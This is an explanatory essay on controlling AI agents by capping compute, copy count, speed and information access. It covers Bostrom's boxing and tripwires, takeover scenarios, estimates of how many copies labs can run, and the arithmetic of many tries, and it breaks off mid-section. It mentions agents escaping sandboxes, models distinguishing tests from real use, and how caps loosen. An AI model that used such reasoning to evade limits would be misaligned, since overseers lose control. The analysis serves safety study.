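# Human control over AI agents through compute, copy count and information access

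## What can be limited, and where the idea comes from

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps by using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Agents write software, look things up and run experiments, often for hours without a person watching each step. The people who own or rent the computers that agents run on can decide how many copies of an agent run, how fast the copies work and what information reaches them. This form of control does not require understanding what goes on inside the model, and writers on AI safety discussed it well before capable agents existed.

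### What an agent needs in order to run

The core of an AI agent is a large file of numbers called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, describes them as the strengths of the connections in an artificial neural network. Training adjusts the weights until the network performs well, and the computing work this takes is called training compute. According to the report, the first stage of training alone takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Running the finished model takes more computing work, called inference compute, every time someone uses it. A copy is one running instance of a model, and all copies of a model use the same weights.

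An AI model runs only when somebody loads its weights onto chips and feeds it input. An agent also needs permission to act, such as edit access to a file, a login or an internet connection. Without the chips, the input or the permission, the agent stops, or at least stops affecting anything.

Suppose the owner of an online shop asks a coding agent to find out why the checkout page charges the wrong sales tax. A program around the model, called scaffolding, sends the model the request and a list of tools. The model's reply names a tool to use, such as a search of the shop's code for the word "tax". The scaffolding runs the search, adds the result to the conversation and sends it all back to the model, which replies with the next step. *FlowPlan* (2026), a paper on making coding agents cheaper, describes the same cycle, which repeats until the model's output marks the task as complete. Models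 read and write text in tokens, each about three quarters of an English word. Each call to the model includes the whole conversation so far, so the number of tokens processed climbs quickly.

*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured how many tokens eight models used as agents on 500 real software problems, with each model attempting each problem four times. The agents used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a chat about code. In one run, an agent took 31 rounds to fix a problem in an astronomy library, starting with a plan and ending with a summary of the fix. Across all the runs of one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, roughly a third of the rounds were used to change code and slightly fewer to search and read it.

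A user who wants to limit such a run can set a token budget, the number of tokens a copy may use before its run ends. Choosing that number is hard because token use is difficult to predict. Bai and colleagues found that one run could use up to 30 times as many tokens as another on the same problem, although the most expensive of the four runs typically cost only about twice as much as the least expensive. Human estimates of difficulty helped little. Of the tasks that experts expected to take a professional under 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average task expected to take over an hour. The models' own forecasts were too low, and their correlation with actual use was at most 0.39.

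A tight budget would therefore cut off many ordinary runs. A looser one still has some use, because success levelled off at middling cost and the most expensive runs repeatedly reopened and re-edited the same files. The eight models date from 2025, and newer ones may waste less. But the problem seems likely to remain, because a budget large enough for a long, legitimate run also leaves room for a run that has gone wrong.

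Besides using a token budget to limit how much a copy does, people can limit where it works with a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep an agent away from everything outside. The copy looking into the sales tax might get the shop's code and some invented orders, but not the customers' card details or the live website. In *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard*, published in Understanding AI, the journalist Timothy Lee described trying Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic, in 2025. The agent asked for permission before running risky commands, but Lee often did not understand the requests, found them tiresome and began to give blanket approval. Restricting the agent to the project folder worked better as a safeguard. OpenAI's Codex and Google's Jules went further and gave each copy its own virtual machine, a simulated computer in a data centre.

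Security engineers use the term "least privilege" for the general rule that each worker should have access only to what the job requires. Lee thinks the rule is easier to apply to agents than to employees. An employee does many jobs in a week and needs many kinds of access, whereas a user can start a separate copy of an agent for each task, with its own sandbox, and delete it afterwards.

### Three limits and the people who hold the switches

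Beyond a single task, the same arrangement lets people limit the number of copies of an agent, the information the copies get and how fast each one works. Several parties control these limits.

| Limit | Developer of the model | Cloud provider | Customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of copies | Caps each customer's total use; decides how many copies to run for itself | Decides how many machines to rent out, and to whom | Starts and stops copies within the developer's caps |
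| Information | Chooses the training data and standing instructions | Controls the network around the machines it rents out | Chooses the files, logins and web access for each task |
| Speed | Chooses how to serve the model; may sell a faster service | Decides which chips to offer | Picks the standard or the faster service |

Anthropic's *Rate limits*, a page of its customer documentation, describes in some detail the limits the developer sets, as of November 2026. The company caps requests and tokens per minute. It also caps monthly spending for all customers except those with individually arranged terms. The standard spending caps range from $500 to $200,000 a month. A customer who reaches the spending cap loses service until the next month, unless Anthropic agrees to a higher limit first. Customers can also set lower caps for parts of their own organisation.

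These figures cap throughput, not the number of copies. Throughput is the total number of tokens that all copies produce in a given time, or the number of copies times the speed per copy. For Claude Opus 5.5, the lowest standard cap on output is 400,000 tokens a minute, which allows 100 copies to write continuously at 4,000 tokens a minute each, or 10 copies at ten times that speed. Anthropic also sells a "fast mode" with its own limits, so speed can to some extent be controlled separately. The closest thing to a limit on copies is a ceiling of 300 requests a minute to create agents, sessions and the like on the company's hosted agent service. This restricts how quickly customers can start new copies, but not how many may run.

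The caps on input are also looser for agents than they appear, because by default Anthropic does not count cached text, which its servers have recently processed and stored. In its example, a customer with a limit of 2 million input tokens a minute can process 10 million if 80% of them come from the cache. Cached text was the largest category of tokens at every stage of the Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent runs that Bai and colleagues analyzed. The exemption is deliberate. Anthropic says the caps are meant to prevent misuse and fraud, manage capacity, share resources fairly and spare customers accidental bills. It does not list restraining agents, so anyone who uses the caps for that is repurposing them.

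A cloud provider may have less control than its ownership of the machines suggests. Amazon's cloud business also offers access to Claude, but according to AWS's *Rate limits and quotas*, Anthropic manages the limits there directly, outside Amazon's own quota system. A provider's own controls are cruder, such as closing an account or shutting down the machines it rents out.

All of this assumes that the developer has kept the weights private. Once a developer releases an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, it loses most of the controls in its column of the table. Whoever has the hardware to run the model decides how many copies run and what information they can access, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that nobody can recall the model.

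### Speed, number and quality

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, gave the best-known account of what such limits would have to contain in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence, meaning an intellect far beyond the human level. A speed superintelligence can do what a human mind does, only much faster. A collective superintelligence is a large number of smaller intellects that together far outperform anything that exists now across many general fields. The EA Forum's *Quality superintelligence* entry defines the third form as at least as fast as a human mind and "qualitatively much more intelligent". Bostrom compares this difference in quality to the one between people and other animals. A chimpanzee could not follow a proof however much extra time it had. *Superintelligence 5*, an online reading group's guide to the chapter, compares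 the three forms to the ways a baker can be better, which are baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, or baking better ones.

A limit on speed directly restricts the speed form of intelligence, and a limit on copies directly restricts the collective form. Neither directly restricts the quality form, because a single slow copy can still reason better than any person. Limits on information don't fit neatly into this scheme. They deprive an agent of material to work with, whichever form its intelligence takes, and they matter less if the agent can work out more for itself.

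Copies and speed are not fully interchangeable. *Superintelligence 5* notes that a person sped up tenfold would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching in parallel would find it only a bit sooner than one. Many copies help most when a task splits into parts, and they add communication overhead. A cap on copies without a cap on speed would therefore leave much of the capacity in place.

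Bostrom also thought that each form could eventually lead to the others. A large number of ordinary copies might do the research that produces a better model. Limits on copies and speed can therefore indirectly slow gains in quality, meaning how well each copy reasons, regardless of how fast it runs or how many copies there are. But they only slow the research that agents carry out, and they cannot undo an improvement once somebody has trained the better model. Developers, meanwhile, are working to raise quality. The main question about this approach to control is whether limits on copies, speed and information still hold when each copy is more capable than the people who set them.

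### Limiting what a system can do, or shaping what it wants

Bostrom sorted the ways of keeping a powerful AI system safe into two families. Capability control limits what the system can do, while motivation selection tries to shape its goals so that it would do no harm even if it could. In a 2014 commentary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, the philosopher John Danaher described Bostrom's four kinds of capability control. Boxing restricts the channels between the system and the world, and today's sandboxes are a modest version of it. Incentive methods arrange the system's surroundings so that it benefits from cooperating. Stunting handicaps the system, for example with slow hardware, little memory or a narrow range of data, so it includes limits on speed and information. Tripwires are tests and detectors that trigger a shutdown if the system crosses some line. Limits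 on the number of copies are not a separate category.

Bostrom was lukewarm about stunting, because a system stunted too much is just another piece of dumb software, while one stunted too little can overcome its handicap. Restricting data is also difficult, since a sufficiently intelligent system might infer a good deal about the rest of the world from facts that look narrow to people, such as those of peptide chemistry. In *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, an earlier Oxford paper on confined systems that only answer questions, Stuart Armstrong is similarly doubtful about limiting input, because the questions themselves give information away. Armstrong still defends imperfect precautions, because a well-designed physical barrier closes other escape routes even if the system might still talk its way out.

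The case for relying on capability control despite these doubts is that it is hard to establish a system's aims. Good behaviour in a test is weak evidence, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that it had become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real use. A cap on chips or a missing network connection limits a system whatever its aims, as long as the system cannot get round it. Armstrong's paper adds the political argument that libertarians, communists and religious groups would want different values in an AI that acts on its own, but could all agree on what it means for a confined system to stay confined and answer accurately.

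Lee's article in Understanding AI is more optimistic. Organisations have always employed people whose motives they could not verify, and they manage by limiting access and reviewing important decisions. Lee argues that variants of these methods should be enough for agents, even those capable of deceit. Lee also does not expect superintelligence, and the argument depends on that more than its tone suggests. One reader replied that a sandbox works only on an agent that is not capable enough to break out.

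*Superintelligence 13*, the reading group's guide to Bostrom's chapter on control, says that boxing, stunting and tripwires seem mostly to buy time for finding a better solution, because somebody less careful can build an unrestrained system that overtakes the restrained one. It adds that this view may be too pessimistic, since a restrained system might be nearly as useful as a trusted one, or useful enough to help people reach a safer position. That depends largely on how much the limits interfere with the work people want the system to do.

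### The visitor to the Stone Age

Richard Ngo's *AGI safety from first principles* (2020) gives much weight to the number of copies, which Bostrom's list omits. It considers two ways in which artificial general intelligence, AI with broadly human abilities or better, might take power from people. A single system might gain power through technological breakthroughs, or many systems with the wrong aims might gather influence until they were stronger than both humans and well-behaved AI systems. Ngo thought the outcome would depend on how fast AI develops, how transparent the systems are, how well people coordinate, and whether developers adopt "constrained deployment". This means using a system only under restrictions, for example on how many copies run and what they can access.

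Ngo compares a trained model with a modern person in the Stone Age, who would know many things nobody else knew but would be in one place and slow to communicate. That person would need a long time to turn the knowledge into power over other people, if they managed it at all. A trained model does not have these limits because it is easy to copy. As Armstrong's paper had already noted, developers need to train a skill only once and can then reproduce it as often as they like. Constrained deployment restores some of the limits.

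A modern visitor has far more knowledge than the Stone Age neighbours but much the same brain. The comparison therefore applies to AI systems that know more than people do, and less to systems that think better. For systems that know more, the number of copies seems to be the main thing to watch. Once the weights exist, that number is limited by the supply of hardware to run them.

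## How computing power sets the number of copies

A chip can do only so much arithmetic in a day, and every token that a model writes takes some of it. Two divisions are enough to estimate how many copies an organisation can run:

tokens per day = inference compute per day ÷ compute per token

number of copies = tokens per day ÷ tokens per copy per day

AI companies publish little about their hardware or the size of their models, so outsiders have to estimate both. The resulting estimates of the number of copies are rough, but even the low ones are large.

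### From chips to tokens

In October 2025 the research organisation Epoch AI did this calculation for OpenAI's GPT-5 in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* It estimated from press reports that OpenAI had the computing capacity of about 1.1 million Nvidia H100s, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024. About 44% of that capacity, or 480,000 H100 equivalents, ran models for users, and the rest went to training and experiments.

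An H100 chip can theoretically do 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). At that rate, 480,000 of them would do about 8 × 10²⁵ operations a day. Real systems are much slower, partly because chips wait for data from memory. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI got 5% to 30% of the theoretical maximum and estimated about 10²⁵ operations a day.

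A model does about two operations per token for each weight it uses, and many models use only some of their weights at a time. OpenAI keeps GPT-5's size secret, but Epoch guesses that it uses 50 to 300 billion weights at a time, which means 100 to 600 billion operations per token. At 10²⁵ operations a day, that gives 17 to 100 trillion tokens a day, which Epoch rounded to 10 to 100 trillion.

Epoch also estimated the number of tokens per day from usage. ChatGPT was probably sending around 4 billion messages a day, or 16 trillion tokens at an assumed 4,000 tokens per message. Adding a quarter for customers who reach the model through their own software brings the total to 20 trillion. Combining both methods gave a median of 19 trillion. The two methods rely on different evidence, so their agreement gives the estimate some support, but the message length and the size of the model are both guesses.

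Converting tokens to copies requires assuming a speed. A copy that writes non-stop at 50 tokens a second produces 4.32 million tokens a day, so 19 trillion tokens a day is the output of about 4.4 million copies. At 35 tokens a second, it would be 6.3 million copies. Agents also pause while their tools run, so the number of copies in the middle of a task could be even higher.

### From tokens to workers

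Epoch was more interested in how much human work this output amounts to, and estimated it in two ways that gave very different answers. One uses the speed of human thought, about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. On that basis, OpenAI could run 80 million "digital workers", but this assumes that a GPT-5 token achieves as much as a token of human thought.

The other rate comes from tests by METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete. GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a software task that takes a person an hour, which is 3 to 33 times as many tokens as a person would think in an hour. Eight hours of such work would take 0.8 to 8 million tokens, which reduces the workforce to between 2.4 and 24 million. But GPT-5 needs far fewer tokens to translate a text than a human translator would think while doing the same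 work, so no single exchange rate covers every kind of work.

Epoch AI's combined estimate was 7 million digital workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. The median implies that one person's working day equals about 2.7 million tokens, so a copy running around the clock at 50 tokens a second would do the work of 1.6 people. This applies only to tasks the model can do, and Epoch did not think OpenAI could replace 7 million employees. Even the low end of the interval is about 40 digital workers for each employee of the leading AI companies, which Epoch estimated had around 10,000 staff combined. One person could not watch that many closely, even if they did nothing else.

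*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) applies the same method to AI research. It divides 10 trillion tokens a day, its figure for OpenAI, by 500,000 tokens per researcher-day, a figure from a benchmark in which models worked on research problems for up to eight hours. The result is the equivalent of 20 million researchers, or 2 million to 200 million after allowing for a tenfold error either way. The estimate assumes that AI systems with expert ability will cost about as much to run as today's models. If they cost a hundred times as much, the central estimate falls to 200,000, which is still far more than the thousands of researchers the AI companies employ.

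### The hardware at the end of 2025

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.74 million H100 chips at the end of 2025, about 17 times as much as two years earlier. Epoch derived the figure from OpenAI's disclosure that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power, using the power needs of the Nvidia chips on sale at the time. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud spending gave 1.64 million.

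OpenAI used roughly half of its computing power in 2025 for inference. That half is about 870,000 H100 equivalents, 1.8 times the 480,000 in the October estimate. If nothing else in that estimate changed, OpenAI could produce about 35 trillion tokens a day, enough to run 8 million copies at 50 tokens a second each.

| Company | H100 equivalents, December 2025 | 90% interval | Copies if half ran a model like GPT-5 at 50 tokens a second |
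|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 8.0 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 7.3 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 5.5 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 4.6 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 2.8 million |

The last column only compares scale. The companies run different models, and Epoch AI notes that Anthropic spent most of its computing budget on research and training in 2025. But any of them could move capacity from research to inference and run more copies without buying more chips.

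The table probably also leaves out the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers. Including them may increase OpenAI's total by up to a quarter, but OpenAI may not have operational control over them. A company's limit on its own chips would therefore not apply to every copy of its model.

These figures are a year old. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cited forecasts that imply a roughly fourfold increase in computing power for OpenAI and Anthropic during 2026. OpenAI could then run about 32 million copies, if its newer models need no more computing per token than GPT-5. Token counts have also risen steeply. Google processed 3.2 quadrillion tokens in May 2026, or about 100 trillion a day, according to the investment research firm PitchBook (2026), though this very likely includes the models' input as well as their output.

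### Why training leaves room for so many copies

A developer that has just trained a large model necessarily has the hardware to run many copies of it. Suppose it trained the model on 20 trillion tokens in 100 days. Its chips processed 200 billion tokens a day, and if they work as quickly when running the finished model, they can keep 46,000 copies writing at 50 tokens a second. This calculation depends on how many tokens the chips processed per day and doesn't require the model's size, because a larger model requires more computation per token in both training and use.

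The true number could be higher or lower. Running a model takes less arithmetic per token than training it because the weights no longer change, but it tends to leave more of the chips' capacity idle. Large developers also own or rent much more hardware than one training run needs. According to Epoch AI, a company with a million H100 equivalents could do dozens of GPT-4-scale training runs at once. Counting this extra hardware raises the estimates from tens of thousands of copies to millions.

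Tom Davidson, then an analyst at the foundation Open Philanthropy, argued in a 2023 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that because AI systems train on "millions of days of experience", it is fairly obvious that their owners can run millions of them. But the number of copies also depends on how long training took. The 20 trillion tokens in the example are 4.6 million days of output at 50 tokens a second, but the chips took 100 days to process them, so they can run 46,000 copies at that speed, not 4.6 million. If each copy produces only a human's 240,000 tokens a day, the same chips could support about 830,000 copies. That is close to Davidson's guess of perhaps a million copies of GPT-4, which he had not worked out and thought might be too high. For the first AI able to replace all the staff of an AI company, Davidson expected 100 million copies.

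Holden Karnofsky's earlier forecast, in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, imagined a system arriving around 2036 that could do nearly any job a person can do remotely. Karnofsky assumed that training it would take 10³⁰ operations and running it would take 10¹⁴ operations a second. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years, so the computation used for training could instead run several hundred million copies for a year each. The assumption about running the system looks cautious compared with GPT-5, which needs 0.5 to 3 × 10¹³ operations a second at 50 tokens a second on Epoch's figures. But the training run is far larger than anything possible with today's hardware. The 480,000 H100 equivalents that OpenAI used for inference would take more than 270 years to do 10³⁰ operations at the rate Epoch assumed.

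*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, is more detailed and has a nearer date. Dean estimated that a leading company using only 6% of its computing power to run AI researchers could run 300,000 copies at 230 tokens a second in early 2027, and 600,000 at 430 by the end of the year, though the document's summary gives about a million. Those 600,000 copies would write 22 trillion tokens a day, more than Epoch AI's 2025 estimate of OpenAI's entire daily output. The hardware forecast has held up so far. Dean expected the world to have 18 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI later estimated that chipmakers had sold about 20 million, of which perhaps 16 million were in operation.

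In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that he expects developers to be able to use the resources that trained a powerful model to run millions of copies of it, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed.

Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* objects that chips running copies cannot also train the next model or test research ideas. It argues that if experiments are the bottleneck, and an AI researcher's ideas are only as good as the best human's, it makes sense to run no copies at all. This is a good reason to expect fewer copies than the maximum, and Dean's forecast is partly in line with this, with 35% of the company's computing power going to experiments by the end of 2027 and only 6% to running the AI researchers. But the argument is about what a company would choose to do, and the hardware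 could still run the maximum if the company, or anyone else in control of the chips, chose differently.

### More copies, faster copies or longer thinking

The same chips can run many slow copies or a few fast ones, but the exchange is not one for one. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) shows why with a simplified calculation for a rack of 72 Nvidia chips running Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model with a trillion weights. Each time the rack produces a token, it must read the weights from memory. One reading can serve many copies at once, so each token takes less chip time as more copies share the reading.

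Before corrections for real-world losses, a single copy running on the rack takes 0.87 seconds to write 1,000 tokens. With 870 copies running, each takes 1.3 seconds. Each copy is therefore a third slower, but total output is almost 600 times higher. Beyond 870 copies, the rack's arithmetic capacity is fully used, so doubling the number of copies halves the speed of each.

Dean calculated that 1,000 specialised chips of a kind expected in 2027 could run anywhere from 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second each to 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second each. The fast copies are 30 times as quick, but together they write only about a fifteenth as much. A rule that limited only the speed of agents could therefore leave a company able to run far more of them on the same chips.

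A company can also use its tokens to let copies think longer. If an hour-long software task takes 100,000 to 1 million tokens, 19 trillion tokens a day are enough for 19 to 190 million such tasks. If the copies use ten times as many tokens on each task, perhaps to check their work or try several approaches, they complete a tenth as many on the same hardware.

The number of copies also depends on how much text each one keeps in view. Epoch AI estimated how fast the world's GB200 and GB300 chips, Nvidia's newest at the end of 2025 and about 40% of all AI computing power, could run Kimi K2.6. They could generate 20 billion tokens a second with inputs of 8,000 tokens, but only 500 million with inputs of 128,000. At 35 tokens a second per copy, the slowest speed Epoch thought users would accept, that is enough for 570 million copies with the shorter inputs and 14 million with the longer ones.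 Agents tend to have long inputs because their conversations grow with every step, so counts based on short chats are too high for them.

Agents need machines besides the ones that run the model. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) tested whether agents do better in groups, using more than 8,000 agent runs. For one chip-programming task, a single team of 100 agents needed 100 sandboxes, 100 H100 chips to test its work and 40 H200 chips, all at once for 12 hours. This demand was so high that the researchers ran large teams on only four tasks. Anyone who controls the sandboxes and test machines can therefore also limit the number of working agents, at least for work of this kind.

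Neither a cap on how many copies run at once nor a token budget for each copy fixes how many tokens the copies can write in a day. If a company allows 100 copies at a time, they can write 432 million tokens a day at 50 tokens a second each, and 4.3 billion at ten times that speed. If the company instead gives each copy a budget of 1 million tokens, a copy stops after five and a half hours, or after 33 minutes at the higher speed, but users can start thousands of copies side by side. Using both rules does not fix the daily total either if a new copy can replace each one that stops. To fix the total, the company has to limit how many copies start in a day or set one budget that all of them share.

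Some employers already set a kind of shared budget in money, so the number of copies it can run depends on the model's price. According to reports cited by Epoch AI, some software engineers at Apple may use up to $300 worth of tokens a day. That buys about 5 million output tokens from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, enough to run slightly more than one copy non-stop at 50 tokens a second. It buys 25 million from the cheaper Kimi K2.6, enough for nearly six copies at the same speed.

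### Why a cap set in chips loosens over time

Inspectors can count chips because they are physical objects, which makes them attractive to cap. But the number of copies also depends on the computing work per token. If engineers halve that work, the same chips can run twice as many copies. A cap of 480,000 H100 equivalents initially allows 4.4 million copies, but it allows 8.8 million after one halving and 35 million after three.

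Costs have been falling much faster than in that example. Chan and colleagues cite estimates that the price of running a model at a given level of ability fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the ability. Part of the decline came from cheaper hardware, which does not affect a cap counted in H100 equivalents. But if better software let the same hardware run even three times as many copies each year, 4.4 million copies would become 13 million within a year and 40 million within two.

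Some of the savings come from running the same model more efficiently. *Breaking the Space Barrier and its Application to Language Model Inference* (2026) describes new software for serving models and reports tests of it. With 16 agents running in parallel, total output rose from 125.5 tokens a second on standard software to 271.1 on the new software. With eight agents it rose by 57%, but the job took slightly longer because the agents wrote 80% more tokens. The extra output did not improve the work. With 16 agents, 10 passed their checks with the new software and 11 with the old. More throughput can go into longer answers instead of more copies or better results. The model tested had only about 2 billion weights, so the gain may not carry over to the largest models.

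Large systems probably have room for improvement too. Epoch assumes that OpenAI uses between 5% and 30% of theoretical capacity. Going from the low end of that range to the high end would increase output sixfold without a new chip or a new model.

The unit of measurement is also a weak point. Epoch AI defines an H100 equivalent by operations on 8-bit numbers, but newer Nvidia chips can do about twice as many operations on 4-bit numbers. A company that switched to the smaller format could do more arithmetic without raising its official count of H100 equivalents. The unit also ignores memory, which often limits how fast a model generates text. The specialised chip in Dean's forecast counts as 100 H100s for arithmetic but moves data as fast as 200. Two companies under the same cap could therefore run quite different numbers of copies, and companies that designed chips around the measurement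 would have an advantage.

Smaller models that match the ability of older, larger ones also save computing power. In Dean's forecast, the leading company's best model shrinks from 10 trillion weights to 2 trillion during 2027 while becoming much more capable. A company can use such savings to run more copies of a model as good as last year's, or the same number of copies of a better one. In the second case, a cap on chips appears to work, because the number of copies does not change even though each copy thinks better.

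The copies might also do the research that reduces the computing power each copy needs. In a model by Chan and colleagues, the stock of chips is fixed. If all software progress goes into making inference more efficient, the number of automated researchers grows in proportion to efficiency, and the additional researchers find further improvements. Whether progress then accelerates or slows depends on a quantity called r, which compares the gain from extra research effort with the rate at which new ideas become harder to find. Progress accelerates if r is above 1. Estimates of r for three areas of AI research had central values between 1.2 and 1.9, but in two of the three the 90% interval extended below 1. The estimates were also based on the efficiency of training models rather than running them, and rapid growth in the supply of chips during the period studied may have inflated them.

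A cap might weaken this loop by leaving fewer chips for experiments. It is unclear how much this would help, because nobody knows whether experiments have to grow with the largest models to stay useful. To keep the number of copies constant, regulators or companies would have to know how much efficiency had improved and lower the cap to match. Setting the cap in tokens avoids that problem but requires metering the tokens, which is harder for an outsider than counting chips.

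### The chips outside the leading companies

Even a strict cap at the five companies in the table would cover only about 38% of the world's AI computing power. Their combined total is about 6.1 million H100 equivalents, out of the 16 million that Epoch AI estimated were in operation at the end of 2025. That estimate assumes new chips take three months to come into use. If they take six months, the operating total falls to 12 million and the five companies' share rises to about half.

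Smaller developers use the rest, as do companies that run open-weight models, generate images and video, or do research in biology and robotics. Companies also use much of it to choose which posts and advertisements people see. Google and Meta together own about a third of the world's AI computing power, but their AI labs use perhaps half of that share.

The roughly 10 million H100 equivalents outside the five companies could run about 90 million copies of a model like GPT-5 at 50 tokens a second, if they did nothing else. One per cent of those chips could run 900,000 copies. This capacity matters for an open-weight model from the day of release, but for a model with private weights it matters only if the weights get out or the developer rents more chips.

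Computing capacity moves between companies quickly. In 2026 xAI, now part of SpaceX, agreed to rent its entire Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100 equivalents, to its rival Anthropic. A cap on the chips a company owns would not cover rented capacity, so it would hardly affect OpenAI or Anthropic, which rent nearly all of their hardware.

The leading companies' share of the world's AI computing power may rise. In an illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% and increase their computing power a third faster than the world total grows, reaching 40% in two and a half years and about 80% in five. Limits at these two companies would then cover most of the copies that the world's chips could run, but the remaining fifth would probably be more computing power than the whole world has now.

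## What many copies can do together

A large AI company's chips can run millions of copies, so a strict cap on copies would remove a lot of capacity. How much safety it would add depends on what the copies could have done together. Copies can all attempt the same problem, pool their answers, or split a large job into parts, and a cap affects each differently.

### Many tries at the same problem

If one copy solves a problem with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. The chance that k separate copies all fail is (1 − p)ᵏ, so the chance that at least one succeeds is:

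1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 1%, 100 copies have a 63% chance of at least one success, and 700 copies have a 99.9% chance.

| Chance that one copy succeeds | 10 copies | 100 copies | 700 copies | 10,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 50% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 7% | 63% |

A cap on the number of copies matters most when any one copy is unlikely to succeed. If each copy has a 10% chance of success, a cap of 100 makes little difference, because at least one of the 100 is almost certain to succeed. If each has a 0.1% chance, reducing the number of copies from 700 to 100 cuts the chance that at least one succeeds from 50% to about 10%. The same arithmetic applies to behaviour that nobody wants. If one copy in 10,000 would do something dangerous during a task, a company that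 runs 100 copies has a 1% chance of an incident, and a company that runs 30,000 has a 95% chance.

Better reasoning can replace a large number of tries. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) gives the example of a ten-step problem where a model gets each step right half the time. Each try has about a one in a thousand chance of success, so the model needs 709 tries to reach a 50% chance of solving the problem. A better model that got each step right 80% of the time would have almost the same chance after six tries. A cap of 100 copies would therefore hinder the first model but not the better one.

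The formula gives the chance that at least one result is right, but somebody still has to recognise which one. This is easy when the result is a program that has to pass a set of tests, and much harder when it is a business plan.

The formula also treats p as fixed, but a 1% success rate is usually an average over easier and harder problems. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, checked the formula on 128 maths problems that a family of small models had attempted many times. The results matched the formula on each problem, but success across the whole set rose much more slowly, because some problems had such a small p that they remained unsolved after a very large number of tries.

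Suppose a model has a 2% chance of solving each problem in half of a set and no chance of solving the rest, so its average success rate is 1%. If every problem had a 1% chance, 100 copies would solve 63% of the set and 700 copies would solve 99.9%. In this case, 100 copies would solve only 43% and 700 would solve 50%, after which further copies would add nothing.

In practice, repeated runs help less than they would if every problem were equally likely to be solved. In October 2025 Epoch AI ran GPT-5 32 times on 290 difficult maths problems from the FrontierMath benchmark. One run solved 29% of them, and all 32 runs together solved 46%. Going from one run to two added 5.4 percentage points, while going from 16 to 32 added only 1.5. If every problem had had the same 29% chance of being solved in each run, 32 runs would have solved practically all of them. Epoch AI then picked ten of the unsolved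 problems at random and gave GPT-5 another 100 tries at each, and it solved none. This doesn't rule out a very small chance of success on each try, but Epoch AI guessed that GPT-5 would never solve more than 50% of the problems, however often it tried.

Access to information seems to have helped more than repeated runs. ChatGPT Agent, the only system in the comparison that could search the web, solved 14 problems that no other system solved, and Epoch AI thinks the search tool is the likely reason. The 32 runs of GPT-5 solved just one problem that nothing else had solved.

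Newer models have since solved problems that earlier models had failed to solve in repeated attempts. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, ten runs of GPT-5.4 together solved 38% of the problems in the benchmark's hardest tier, including one that no earlier model had solved. The 2025 test had left out this tier.

### One copy can also try many times

Limiting the number of copies doesn't limit the number of attempts, because a single copy can keep trying until its tokens run out. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026. They compared one long run, in which a model could submit up to 999 answers, with ten shorter runs that shared the same total token budget.

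Ten runs did much better than one on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions from many fields, raising the success rate from 42% to 61%. The gains were small on longer tasks, with success rising from 67% to 70% on a set of software problems and from 63% to 65% on 12 problems from FrontierMath. Splitting the budget also helped only when each run still had many tokens to use. On the software problems, ten runs did better than one only once the total exceeded about 23 million tokens.

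The benefit of splitting was smaller for newer models. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did worse on the FrontierMath problems with ten runs than with one, though 12 problems are too few to draw a firm conclusion. If the trend continues, a company under a cap on copies could give all its tokens to a few long runs and perform almost as well on this kind of work.

Limiting feedback can make repeated tries less productive. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting answers raised scores by 25 percentage points when the models learned whether each answer was right, but only 9 when they did not. An agent that gets no feedback has more trouble knowing when to stop or change its approach.

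### Why copies repeat each other's mistakes

People often average a group's estimates, hoping that the errors will cancel. If the errors are independent and unbiased, the typical error of the average of N estimates shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. The average of thirty estimates would then have less than a fifth of the error of a single estimate.

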